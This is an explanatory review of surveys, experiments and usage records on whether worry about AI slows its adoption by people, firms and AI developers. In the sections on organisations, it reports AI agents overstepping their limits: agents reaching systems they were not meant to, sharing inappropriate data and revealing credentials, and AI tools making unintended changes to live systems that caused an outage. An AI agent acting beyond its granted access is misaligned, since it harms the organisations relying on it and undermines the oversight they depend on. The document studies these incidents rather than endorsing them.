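Age could create a misleading correlation in the opposite direction. Weekly use was 31% among people aged 25 to 34 and under 5% among those aged 75 or over. If older people are more likely to name loss of human agency as a concern, people with that concern will tend to use AI less, even if it never stopped anyone from using it. Knowledge could also be a result of use, since using a chatbot every week is a good way to learn how it works and where it fails. The table can therefore help a forecaster guess who uses AI,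 but it can't show what would happen if more people became worried.

In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) found a similar pattern among 139 students, most of them in computer or data science. They asked how concerned the students were about twelve named risks, such as bias and job losses. Students specialising in AI-related fields were more concerned than the others, and also more willing to adopt AI.

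The students then read about ten uses of AI, such as a system that ranks job applicants, with no mention of what might go wrong. They rated how risky each use seemed and how willing they would be to adopt it. Here, higher perceived risk was associated with lower willingness to adopt. The AI specialists saw less risk in these examples than the other students did, even though they were more concerned about risks in general.

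This fits the principle of compatibility, because the second set of questions was about specific uses of AI. In another survey, *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Based Precision Mental Health Technologies Among Psychology Trainees*, trainees who saw more risk in AI tools had a weaker intention to use them. But both studies measured willingness or intention at the same time as perceived risk, and neither measured what people later did.

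### Developers trust AI less and use it more

Software developers are a good group for studying newer attitudes because they adopted AI early and many use it every day. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, surveys them each year, and more than 49,000 people took part in 2025. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that use rose while trust fell. The share of developers using or planning to use AI tools rose from 76% to 84% in a year, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). The share who distrusted the accuracy of AI output rose from 31% to 46% that year, according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping, Even as Use Rises* (2025).

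These totals don't show whether distrustful developers used AI less than the others, but they do show that more than half of the distrustful developers used it, assuming that much the same people answered both questions. In the breakdown that The Decoder published, 47.1% used AI daily, 17.7% weekly and 13.7% monthly, which leaves 21.5% who weren't using it. Even if all of these non-users distrusted AI, another 24.5% of developers distrusted it and still used it.

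Much of this distrust probably came from experience. Developers' main complaint was that AI output was "almost right". The code looked plausible and ran, but still wasted their time. Someone who has never used an AI coding tool is less likely to have run into this problem, so it is a revealed barrier, one that people discover through use.

Developers who distrust an AI tool can also keep using it and test its code before they rely on it. Some worries can't be tested this way. A user who fears that a chatbot company will leak her messages can only choose what to type. Rising use among distrustful developers is therefore weak evidence that people will ignore worries about privacy or harm to society.

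The exact level of trust is uncertain, since ADTmag quotes two figures from Stack Overflow for 2025, 33% and 29%. Respondents are also not a random sample of developers, as Our World in Data points out, and frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the survey. In 2026, Stack Overflow changed its question about use from AI tools in "your development process" to AI tools or agents "in your role at work", so a change in reported use between 2025 and 2026 could come from the new wording.

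### Surveys that follow the same people

Repeated surveys of the same people can show whether someone's use changes when their worry does. Among 222 Dutch students surveyed twice, eight months apart, ChatGPT use fell. Changes in students' trust in ChatGPT and in how creepy they found it helped predict changes in how much they used it. This is better evidence than the British pairs because it compares each student's answers with their own earlier ones. However, trust and use changed over the same eight months, so some students may have stopped using ChatGPT for other reasons and then become less comfortable with it.

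People's use of AI can also change separately from their attitudes to it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year, during which their self-reported dependence on AI rose. On a five-point scale, their negative attitudes to AI fell from 3.45 to 3.17, but their positive attitudes also fell, from 3.84 to 3.65. Their dependence might have risen because they worried less, although their lower enthusiasm should have reduced it. Using AI may simply have become a habit. These are averages, so they don't show whether the people whose worry fell most also became the most dependent.

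Using AI can also change attitudes toward it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), 981 people used AI every day for a month, and the share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. The share rose by 11.6 points among people told to talk to the AI about personal matters and by 9.5 points among those who could talk about anything, but fell by 1.2 points among those who had to stick to other subjects.

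People in this study seem to have become more comfortable with the specific activity they had practised. A survey at the end of the month would have found that those who confided in AI felt better about doing so, and a reader could easily have concluded that their comfort came first. The study measured preference, not fear, so it doesn't show that their worries about privacy or accuracy went away.

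News coverage seems to have had less influence than experience. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* combined repeated surveys with an analysis of news stories about ChatGPT and found that exposure to the news did not ultimately change how people saw ChatGPT's impact on society. If that holds more widely, many alarming stories may not make people more worried, let alone use AI less.

### Experiments with warnings

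In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) warned randomly chosen participants about AI and recorded how much everyone used it. Teams of three Chinese students had 40 minutes to design a product, such as a combined backpack and pet accessory. About 30 teams could use an AI assistant during the first 15 minutes. About 30 others had the same access, but each answer ended with a reminder that AI output may be inaccurate or incomplete and that the team should discuss it.

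The warned teams sent the assistant 12.5 queries on average, compared with 14.9 for the unwarned teams, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The warning had a clearer effect on what the teams did with the answers. In the warned teams' designs, 47% of the text matched AI output, compared with 65% in the unwarned teams' designs (p = 0.02).

But the teams had little reason to avoid the assistant, since they were short of time and the best designs earned a bonus. The warning was also about mistakes the students could correct themselves. A warning about a harm they couldn't fix, such as a leak of their data, might have affected the number of queries more, or not at all.

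Other randomised warnings also had narrow effects. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people who received a warning were less swayed by a political conversation with an AI. Their overall trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, too little to distinguish from no change. It seems people can become more careful about one danger without thinking worse of AI in general. If so, a survey question about overall trust could miss an important effect.

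In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offered 610 people a choice between a standard basket of products and one personalised by AI. To get the personalised basket, people had to share data that could leak to price-setting algorithms. When participants knew the chance of a leak was 30%, the privacy risk made no difference to how many chose personalisation. People rarely know the odds in real life, so this result may not apply to most decisions about AI.

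Like warnings, information about AI's benefits can fail to change how much people use it. When researchers told a group of workers how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save them, the workers moved their own estimates closer to the experts' but were no more likely to use ChatGPT in the next two weeks. Workers named restrictions on its use and a need for training as the main obstacles.

Two studies added warnings to people's everyday chatbot use. In *GPTFootprint* (Graves, Peng and colleagues, 2025), nine students installed a browser extension that showed how much energy and water their ChatGPT queries consumed. They said they had learned a lot, and several felt guilty. Over the week, four of them used ChatGPT less, four used it more and one didn't change. Total queries rose by 18.6%, but one student with a lot of writing to do increased their use by 1,500%, so the total is weak evidence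 of the extension's effect. Five of the nine said ChatGPT was too useful for them to cut back for the sake of the environment. That might also help explain why the British respondents who worried about the climate were not light users.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day. A second AI model checked each chatbot answer for problems such as invented facts, flattery and overconfidence, but participants saw its findings only in the second week. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. Yet the number of chatbot answers in the logs rose from 3,171 to 3,503.

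Some people did change how they used the chatbot. They challenged or corrected it after 6.2% of flagged answers in the second week, up from 2.4% in the first, when they couldn't see the flags. But when Elangovan and colleagues also counted fact-checking and requests for sources, the overall increase was not consistent enough across participants to rule out chance. A few people said they had cut back on personal or high-stakes questions, which would not show up in a count of answers.

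The study had no control group, so the participants might have used the chatbot more in the second week anyway. They could also earn up to $40 for rating the flags, which gave them a reason to keep chatting. Because every participant was already a heavy user, the results can't show whether such warnings would put off someone who has never tried AI.

The flags also reassured some participants. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged", and four of the five people whose trust in chatbots rose linked this to the tool reassuring them or to answers it had not flagged. On average, participants also reported looking for alternative viewpoints less often in the second week. These users saw the tool as a safeguard as well as a warning, which can make worried people more willing to rely on AI.

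## Do organisations that worry about AI deploy it more slowly?

Worry about AI might slow organisations more than individuals. A person can try a chatbot in a minute, but an organisation usually has to choose a supplier, connect the system to its data and answer to customers if something goes wrong, and a worried lawyer or security officer can object at each step. Statistical offices have also asked firms directly why they don't use AI, so there are better figures on organisations' reasons than on most people's.

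### European firms that considered AI

The share of EU firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. Nearly all of the increase came after 2023, when the share was 8.1%. These figures cover firms with at least ten employees that use any of a list of AI technologies. (Eurostat lengthened the list from seven technologies to eight in 2025, so part of the latest rise comes from the definition.)

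Eurostat also collects reasons from firms that have considered AI but don't use it. These firms made up 11.1% of all firms in 2025, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI (the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry). The last column below multiplies the 2025 figures by 11.1%.

| Reason for not using AI | Firms that considered it, 2024 | Firms that considered it, 2025 | All firms, 2025 |
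|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 70.9% | 70.3% | 7.8% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 52.5% | 53.6% | 6.0% |
| Data protection and privacy | 48.8% | 52.7% | 5.9% |
| AI not useful to the firm | 20.7% | 17.8% | 2.0% |

Cost, at 38.4%, ranked below the two legal and privacy worries, according to AI World's *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (2026).

If every firm that gave privacy as a reason for not using AI had adopted it, about 26% of EU firms would have been using AI instead of 20%. Privacy concerns probably reduced adoption by less than this, because firms could give several reasons. At least 44% of the firms that named privacy also lacked expertise, so many of them would have struggled to use AI even without privacy concerns.

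Among firms that seriously considered AI, though, privacy seems to matter a good deal. About 31% of EU firms either used AI or had considered it. Of these, 64% were using it, and 19% had held back and named privacy as a reason. The other 69% of EU firms had never considered AI, and Eurostat didn't ask them why. Some may have dismissed it at once because they had read about data leaks, which would make the 26% upper limit too low.

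Asking firms whether they had considered AI is a good way to exclude those with no interest in it, because the question doesn't mention obstacles. D'Este and colleagues had to identify uninterested firms from their answers about obstacles. But Eurostat asked only non-users about their worries over AI. In its cloud survey, users were as worried about security as non-users, and the same may be true of AI.

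As with the cloud, the percentages depend heavily on which firms are in the denominator. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that 9.3% of large firms (at least 250 employees) had privacy concerns and only 1.6% considered AI not useful. Markeviciute takes the second figure as a sign that most firms see AI's value. But both figures are shares of all large firms, including the majority that already used AI and those that had never considered it, and neither of these groups answered the question.

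The 9.3% rises to about 59% when counting only large firms that had considered AI but not adopted it. The equivalent for medium-sized firms (50 to 249 employees) is about 52%. Yet 55% of large firms used AI, compared with 30% of medium-sized firms and 17% of small ones. As with the cloud, large firms were both more worried and more likely to adopt.

Comparing countries doesn't suggest that worry explains low use either. Only 8.6% of Bulgarian firms used AI, the third-lowest share in the EU. Another 4.9% had considered AI but held back, and 47.7% of those named privacy as a reason, slightly less than the EU average. About 87% had neither used nor considered AI, so stated worries can account for very little of the gap between Bulgaria and the rest of the EU.

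Across the EU, privacy concern rose by four points between 2024 and 2025, although more firms were using AI. This could have happened without any firm becoming more worried. Firms that considered AI in 2024 and adopted it the next year left the group that Eurostat asks for reasons for not using it. If the least worried firms adopted first, concern among the rest would rise.

### American and Canadian firms

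The U.S. Census Bureau's business survey covers employers of every size outside farming. The share of firms using AI rose from 17.7% in January 2026 to 21.7% in July, according to *The New AI Divide*, an analysis of the survey data by the office-space company WeWork. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the survey also asked firms that didn't plan to use AI in the next six months why they didn't. Most (61.6%) said AI wasn't applicable to their business, 22% had a limited understanding of what AI can do, 20.7% were concerned about privacy or security, and 13% thought the technology wasn't mature enough.

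These reasons differ sharply from the European ones. In Europe, 70% cited a lack of expertise. In North Carolina, where results closely track the national ones, only about 6% of firms without plans to use AI cited a lack of skilled workers, according to Smith's *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses*.

Most of the difference is probably because the American question went to every firm without plans to use AI, including barber shops and dry cleaners that Eurostat's filter would have removed. If no firm ticked both "not applicable" and privacy, then 54% of the American firms that saw some use for AI named privacy or security, close to the European figure of 53%. Some firms surely ticked both, so the true share is lower, but American firms with a use for AI may not be much less worried than European ones.

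About 56% of American firms had no plans to use AI, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, so the firms that named privacy or security made up about 12% of all firms. If they had all adopted AI, the share of firms using it would have been 30% instead of 18%. This 12-point increase is an upper limit, and it is twice the European one, partly because the American survey also put the question to firms that had never considered AI.

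The Census Bureau had asked a similar question two years earlier, in the winter of 2023–24. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) found that 80.9% of firms with no plans to use AI said it wasn't applicable, and no more than 6.6% were concerned about privacy or security. The share with this concern therefore roughly tripled over the two years, while the share of firms using AI rose from about 5% to 18%.

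Adoption did not fall as concern rose, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, the earlier survey used the Census Bureau's older, narrower question about AI use, so a firm that wanted AI only for its marketing could count as a non-adopter in the first survey and an adopter in the second. Second, many firms stopped considering AI irrelevant and, as with the cloud, may have begun to worry about it only then.

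Larger firms were again more likely both to express concerns about AI and to use it. Among firms with no plans to use AI, 63.3% of those with one to four employees said it wasn't applicable, compared with 42.2% of those with at least 250. The large firms in this group more often cited privacy or the technology's immaturity. Yet 38.8% of all large firms used AI in July, compared with 20.8% of the smallest.

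Finance and insurance firms handle sensitive information, but they use AI more than firms overall. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, 33.9% of them used it in early May 2026, compared with 19.8% of all firms and around 14% of retailers. Banks have strict rules on customer data, but they also have a lot of documents to process. Their higher use shows only that the benefits of AI outweighed any extra caution, and they might have used it even more under looser rules.

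Some respondents may not have known their firm's reasons. During testing of Bonney and colleagues' survey, some respondents worked in accounting and weren't familiar with their company's technical plans. The response rate was also low. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports a rate of around 10% in the winter of 2025–26, or about 117,000 responses. If firms interested in AI were more likely to reply, the survey overstates use and understates how many firms have no need for AI.

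A firm's refusal to adopt AI also doesn't always stop its employees from using it. In the same survey, 22.6% of firms said their employees used AI for work, while only 17.9% said the business itself did. Smith suggests that some employees started using AI before their employers did. Part of the gap may come from the time periods in the questions, which were six months for employees and two weeks for the business. But where employees do use AI that their firm hasn't adopted, managers who held back because of safety concerns have delayed official deployment without preventing the risks they were worried about.

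Canadian figures are similar to American ones. Chawla and Arnburg (2026), in *Survey Evidence on Firm AI Adoption and its Implications*, analysed 314 business leaders' answers to a Bank of Canada survey. Among firms with no plans to use AI in the next year, a majority said it wasn't useful to them. Lack of skilled staff and incompatible software came next, followed by ethical considerations. Regulatory obstacles, including data protection and privacy, ranked lower than cost. But fewer than 100 firms answered this question. The list of reasons also had no option for security or safety, so a firm that feared a data breach had to choose "regulatory obstacles", "ethical considerations" or "other".

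Chawla and Arnburg also found that 29% of firms used AI in their operations very infrequently, as an experiment or in pilot projects, and only 8% used it significantly. The survey had no question about why the 29% hadn't gone further. A security team might have kept AI in the trial stage at these firms, but they all count as users.

### How closely firms follow their plans

A firm that postpones a project because of safety worries should start using AI later than it planned. *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, summarises a working paper that compared firms' expected AI use with their actual use six months later. On average, expected use was within two percentage points of actual use, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. Firms at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and more recently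 at about the expected rate.

WeWork found much the same for 2026. In January, 22.4% of firms expected to be using AI in July, and 21.7% were. However, firms with 100 to 249 employees expected their use to rise by 11 points, to 39.2%, but it rose by only about two points, to 30.5%.

The survey didn't ask these firms what had delayed them. The cause may have been privacy reviews, a shortage of staff, disappointing trials or something else. Part of the shortfall may be chance, since only a small share of American firms are this size. The national totals do rule out safety worries repeatedly causing large, unexpected delays across the economy, but not delays that firms had already allowed for in their plans.

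### Three surveys on AI agents

AI agents should be a harder test than chatbots, because an agent can change files, send messages and place orders before anyone reads its answer. Much of the evidence on how organisations feel about agents comes from vendor surveys.

SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025) surveyed 353 IT professionals at companies with more than 1,000 employees. It reports that 96% of respondents considered agents a growing security threat and that 98% of organisations planned to expand their use of agents within a year. SailPoint sells software that controls which people and programs can reach a company's data, and it hired an outside firm, Dimensional Research, to run the survey.

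SailPoint asked respondents whether AI agents were a growing security risk. 66% answered yes and 30% chose "No, but they will be in the future". SailPoint added the two together, and TechRadar's *Love and hate* then reported that 96% viewed agents as a growing threat, without mentioning that almost a third of them had answered no.

The 98% comes from a question about which teams would deploy new agent-based products in the next twelve months. It includes everyone except the 2% who chose "none of our teams". Only 38% of respondents chose cybersecurity, and the same share chose the support desk, which were the two most common answers. A company with 20,000 employees that planned to give its support desk one new tool would count as expanding. The published answers also don't include "don't know", although 5% of respondents didn't know whether their company was already using agents.

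This result can't show whether companies were pausing deployments to improve security, though SailPoint presents it as evidence that they weren't. A company that had stopped all its agent projects in spring and meant to restart them in autumn would still have named the teams due to get agents.

A survey for Apono, another seller of access controls, seems to show the opposite. According to the trade magazine 24x7, 98% of respondents said that security and data concerns had already slowed agent deployments, added review steps or reduced the scope of projects. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that an outside research firm ran the survey in December 2025. The respondents were 250 senior cybersecurity professionals at organisations with at least 250 employees in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

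In the breakdown that 24x7 published, 77% reported moderate slowdowns or added scrutiny, and 21% reported significant delays or reduced scope. Apono describes both groups as "slowing" in its headline, but an extra review step is a form of mitigation, and an unknown number of the 77% may have added one and still deployed everything on schedule. Only the 21%, or about 53 people, clearly described restraint, so the share of organisations that held back because of security could be anywhere from 21% to 98%.

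NeuralTrust, which sells security software for AI agents, surveyed security chiefs about their organisations' use of agents. It found that 73% were very or critically concerned about the risks. In the same survey, 46% said their organisations had not started using agents, 40% were running pilots, and 10% had agents fully in production.

| Survey | Who answered | What it measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
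| SailPoint | 353 IT professionals with security duties | Plans for the next twelve months | 98% expected at least one team to deploy new agents |
| 24x7, on Apono's survey | 250 senior security professionals | Effect of concerns on projects so far | 98% reported delay, added review or reduced scope |
| NeuralTrust | Security chiefs | Stage reached | 46% not started, 40% piloting, 10% fully in production |

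### How all three can be right

These results can describe the same company. Suppose an insurer decides in January to use agents in claims, billing and IT support from March. After its security team objects, it drops the claims project, starts a trial in IT support in June and postpones billing to the following year. The insurer would be among SailPoint's 98%, because it plans new deployments, and among Apono's 98%, because security concerns delayed and narrowed its projects. In NeuralTrust's survey, it would count as "not started" in May and "piloting" in July.

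Worry about AI can affect a company's deployment plans, pace or scope without affecting the other two. For example, security teams could typically delay agents by three months and deny them access to customer records while nearly every company still expected to deploy more agents next year. None of the three surveys measured how long delays lasted. In Apono's survey, a two-week review and a four-month postponement might both have counted as a moderate slowdown.

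The surveys also can't show whether more worried organisations moved more slowly than less worried ones. In SailPoint's sample, about 14 people thought agents would never be a growing risk and about seven expected no new deployments, which is far too few for a comparison. In Apono's, every respondent agreed that an attack on agents would do more damage than a traditional cyberattack, so there was no group that disagreed to compare them with.

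Answers to NeuralTrust's survey vary more, but the published totals are consistent with anything from a strong deterrent effect to its exact opposite. At least 23% of the security chiefs must have been both highly concerned and at organisations that were piloting agents or had them in production. If the overlap was that small, only about a third of the highly concerned group had started, while everyone else in the sample had. If the overlap was as large as possible, two thirds of the highly concerned group had started and nobody else had.

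The results also depend on who answered. Security leaders see the reviews they order, but may not know that a sales team is already using an agent. They may also have an incentive to report that their objections made a difference. A manager who wanted an agent might say that repeated software failures delayed the project and that the security review took place in the meantime.

SailPoint told invitees that its survey was about their company's use of AI agents, which probably attracted people whose companies used them. The survey found that 82% of companies did. The Census Bureau found in spring 2026 that 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees used any AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the figure at 50% to 60% even among very large firms in information, finance and professional services. SailPoint's companies were larger on average and came from five continents, but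 that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Question wording probably explains some of the rest. SailPoint asked whether the company used "any applications that utilize AI agents", which would include an ordinary customer-service program to which the supplier had added an agent. Chawla and Arnburg note a similar spread in estimates of general AI use in Canada, from about 15% of firms in official figures on use in production to more than 90% in a KPMG survey with a broader definition.

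SailPoint and Apono sell similar products and published opposite headlines, so a sponsor's interest doesn't always push the results in one direction. Either headline can help sell access controls, because companies that are rushing ahead need them for protection and companies that are holding back need them before they can go ahead. In *Agentic AI Risk Survey*, on Apono's website, Avner (2026) writes that the slowdown "is not resistance to innovation" and describes the future of agents as "waiting for the right guardrails". Apono would gain little from finding that companies had considered agents carefully and decided against using them.

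Security leaders can also fear one use of AI while welcoming another. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 92% of respondents were concerned about the security implications of AI agents across their workforce, and 96% said defensive AI significantly improved their security. If the same people answered both questions, at least 88% held both views. Darktrace sells AI-based security software, so it benefits from both answers. But the combination is plausible, and it means a worried security department can be one of the first to buy AI. In SailPoint's survey, 44% of respondents said their cybersecurity teams already used agents, a larger share than said the same of software development.

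### Safeguards on paper

SailPoint's figures suggest that many worried organisations lacked safeguards, which they should have if worry mostly leads organisations to add them. Although 92% of respondents considered governing agents critical to security, only 44% of companies had policies specifically for agents, so at least 48% considered governance critical but had no such policy. Another 39% of companies expected to introduce one within six months and 14% later than that, but SailPoint didn't check later whether they had.

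Technical controls were somewhat more common. Some 62% of companies managed agents' access through identity security software, the kind of product SailPoint sells, and 52% could track and audit all the data their agents used. Another 34% couldn't, and 14% of respondents didn't know. A company that can't tell what an agent has read may not notice when the agent goes beyond its limits, so it has limited means of restricting the agent's use.

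In many companies, the people most likely to object also lacked the information they needed to do so. In 71% of companies, according to respondents, IT had been told about all the data that agents could reach. The figure was 47% for compliance staff, 39% for lawyers and 34% for executives. Some respondents (35%) said that agents, unlike human employees, could get access without approval from teams outside IT, and 34% said that agents got access faster than employees did. A company's lawyers may be very worried about AI in general and still have no effect on a deployment they haven't been told about.

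Concern and deployment are loosely related in organisations, possibly in part because the people who worry about AI are not the ones who deploy it. German companies often chose cloud suppliers before involving their security departments, and AI agents seem to raise the same problem. A survey that asked the lawyers about their worries and the IT department about its deployments would find a large gap between the two, even though neither group had acted against its own views.

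### How supervision changes with experience

Usage records avoid some of these problems because they show what people did. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an analysis of such records in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026). Part of the analysis covers Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. Users can approve the agent's actions one at a time or let it continue without asking.

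New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the work the agent does in response to one instruction. They seem to have switched from checking every step in advance to watching for problems and stepping in when they saw one.

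So counting only prior approvals in a survey would make people seem more careless as they gain experience, while counting only interruptions would make them seem more careful. Whether prior approval or interruption is safer depends on the work. Someone can interrupt an agent halfway through a bad edit and undo it, but once the agent has emailed a customer, it is too late to interrupt.

The records don't include what users worried about, so they can't show that people manually approved fewer actions because they had become less worried. Users who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group even if nobody's habits changed. Individual developers mostly make these decisions, although some employers restrict what their staff can let an agent do.

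Anthropic also examined the actions agents took through its programming interface, which other companies use to build their own products. About 80% of actions came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or a requirement for human approval, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. These figures are rough because Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions from records and couldn't see everything its customers had set up.

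These findings fit the idea that companies restrict what agents may do more than whether to use agents at all. But the findings would look the same if most companies had just started with software development, where mistakes are usually easy to reverse and a person normally reviews the result anyway. To tell whether caution or convenience explains them, researchers would need to know which tasks companies had wanted to give an agent but decided not to.

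Human approval is one of the main safeguards that worried organisations promise when they deploy agents. If the pattern in Claude Code is typical, that safeguard partly weakens as staff gain experience. A company that required approval for every action in its first month may no longer do so a year later, even though its stated policy and its survey answers about safeguards haven't changed.

### What organisations do after an incident

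An incident should be a stronger test of whether concern slows deployment than a general worry, because the organisation has seen its own agent go wrong. In SailPoint's survey, 80% of respondents said their company's agents had acted beyond their intended scope. Respondents reported agents reaching systems they weren't meant to (39%), sharing inappropriate data (31%) and revealing access credentials (23%). The 80% also includes milder cases, such as an agent using the internet unexpectedly.

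If the same people answered both questions, at least 78% had seen an unintended action and still expected their company to deploy more agents within a year. Incidents evidently didn't make many companies give up on agents altogether. But the figure doesn't distinguish a company that changed nothing from one that switched off an agent that leaked data in its HR department and bought a different one for its support desk.

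Companies didn't always add safeguards after an incident either. In SailPoint's survey, at least 36% of respondents reported an unintended action by an agent at a company that still had no policy for agents. SailPoint didn't ask whether the 44% of companies with a policy wrote it before or after their first incident, so the survey can't show whether incidents led to more safeguards.

Official statistics sometimes record a fall in AI use but not the reason for it. Between January and July 2026, AI use among American finance and insurance firms with at least 250 employees fell by about 10 percentage points, to 42.2%, according to WeWork. Among those with 100 to 249 employees, it rose by 11 points, to 62.7%. Changes this large and in opposite directions are probably due in part to small samples. If some large financial firms did stop using AI, the published reasons would include theirs only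 if they also had no plans to use it again within six months.

Single cases show the sequence of events more clearly. Avner mentions press reports that a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business began when the company's own AI tools made unintended changes to live systems. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad permissions rather than the AI. It kept using the tools and required a second person to review access to live systems. Amazon responded to the incident with mitigation, but it also sells AI coding tools to other companies, so it had more reason than most to keep using its own.

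## Do AI developers that warn of danger release more slowly?

The companies that build the most advanced AI profit from systems they also have to supervise, yet some of their leaders have given stark warnings about AI. Release dates are public, so we can compare the warnings with the companies' later releases.

### Who warned

In May 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included hundreds of researchers and the heads of three leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

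The statement mentions no action, company or date, so by the principle of compatibility it should predict little. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, published a more specific open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the three chief executives signed it. Elon Musk did, and in the same month he registered a new AI company, xAI, which released its first chatbot in November. This did not break the letter's terms, because the chatbot was weaker than GPT-4 and the six months were over, but it shows that his signature was not a sign that he would stay out of AI development.

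Comparing worried developers with unworried ones is difficult because few leading developers were unworried. Meta came closest, since its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed fears of extinction. In July 2023 Meta let people download its Llama 2 model and run it themselves, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept their best models on their own servers. This fits the idea that worried developers restrict access to their models more. However, OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to their models, while Meta made its money from advertising, so they would probably have made different choices even if they had agreed about the risks. Comparing one company's decisions at different times is a better guide.

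### How long developers held models back

The best-known delayed release is GPT-2, an OpenAI model that continues a piece of text. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, almost nine months after the announcement. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product to sell, so it lost little by waiting, and critics suspected a publicity stunt. The public also got access to such a model sooner than OpenAI had planned, because two graduate students published their own copy of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

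Anthropic probably lost more from its first delay. According to *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it trained the first version of its Claude model in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and quickly became the best-known company in the field. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, when, by its own account, its lead over publicly available models had shrunk. Anthropic was then a small research company with little sales operation, so caution may not explain the whole delay.

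Google demonstrated its conversational model LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it from general use, partly because false or offensive answers could damage the company's reputation. It held back for about eighteen months, while no rival had a popular chatbot. Less than four months after ChatGPT appeared, Google opened access to Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA. Google still worried about wrong answers, but it now stood to lose much more by waiting.

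OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent those seven months testing the model's safety and changing its behavior, and more than 50 outside experts tried to make it misbehave. Some of that work also made GPT-4 a better product, so not all of the delay counts as restraint. OpenAI hired forecasters to study whether the launch would speed up the race between developers. According to the *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), they predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this risk. OpenAI launched in March anyway, and Microsoft had been using GPT-4 in its Bing search engine since February.

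Later tests were shorter. *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days instead of the months they once had. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. That is plausible for routine checks, and later models often differed less from the ones before them. But someone who had tested GPT-4 told the *Financial Times* that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work, and a test lasting a few days could not find those in the same way.

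OpenAI still delayed a release when it could not undo a mistake. In July 2025, days before it was due to publish a model that anyone could download, Altman postponed the launch for more safety tests and pointed out that the company could never take such a model back. It came out about three weeks later. (A strong Chinese model of the same type had appeared on the day of the postponement, which gave OpenAI another reason to polish its own.)

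In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to a few dozen companies and organisations that look after important software, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. This gave them a chance to fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. Mythos Preview was also expensive to run, so serving a few dozen customers was easier than serving millions.

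| Model | How long the developer held it back | Stated reason | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Almost 9 months | Fake news, spam | Publicity, nothing to sell |
| Claude, 2022–23 | About a year | Safety research, not speeding up the race | Small company, no sales operation |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | 7 months | Safety testing | Improving the product |
| OpenAI's downloadable model, 2025 | About 3 weeks | More safety tests | A strong new rival |
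| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Limited users, no end date at launch | Hacking ability | Cost of running it |

Developers that warn of danger have held models back several times. The long delays came before spring 2023, when few companies could offer anything similar. In the later cases, the developer had a specific concern, such as hacking or a release that nobody could reverse, and mostly responded by choosing who could use the model or adding a few weeks of tests. This pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on only five cases, all of which became famous because of the delay.

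A company may keep a model unreleased for reasons other than safety. In December 2026 Anthropic published charts that include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article. The November model was well ahead of anything Anthropic had released. But even the August model had been unreleased for only about four months, a shorter wait than GPT-4's, and ordinary testing and product work could take that long.

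### Safety frameworks and what happens near a threshold

In a safety framework, a developer tries to decide in advance when its concerns should lead to action. It names a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and tests each new model for it. If a model reaches the threshold set for that ability, the developer has promised to add certain safeguards before going further. This should be more useful to a forecaster than a general warning, because it links a specific test result to a specific action.

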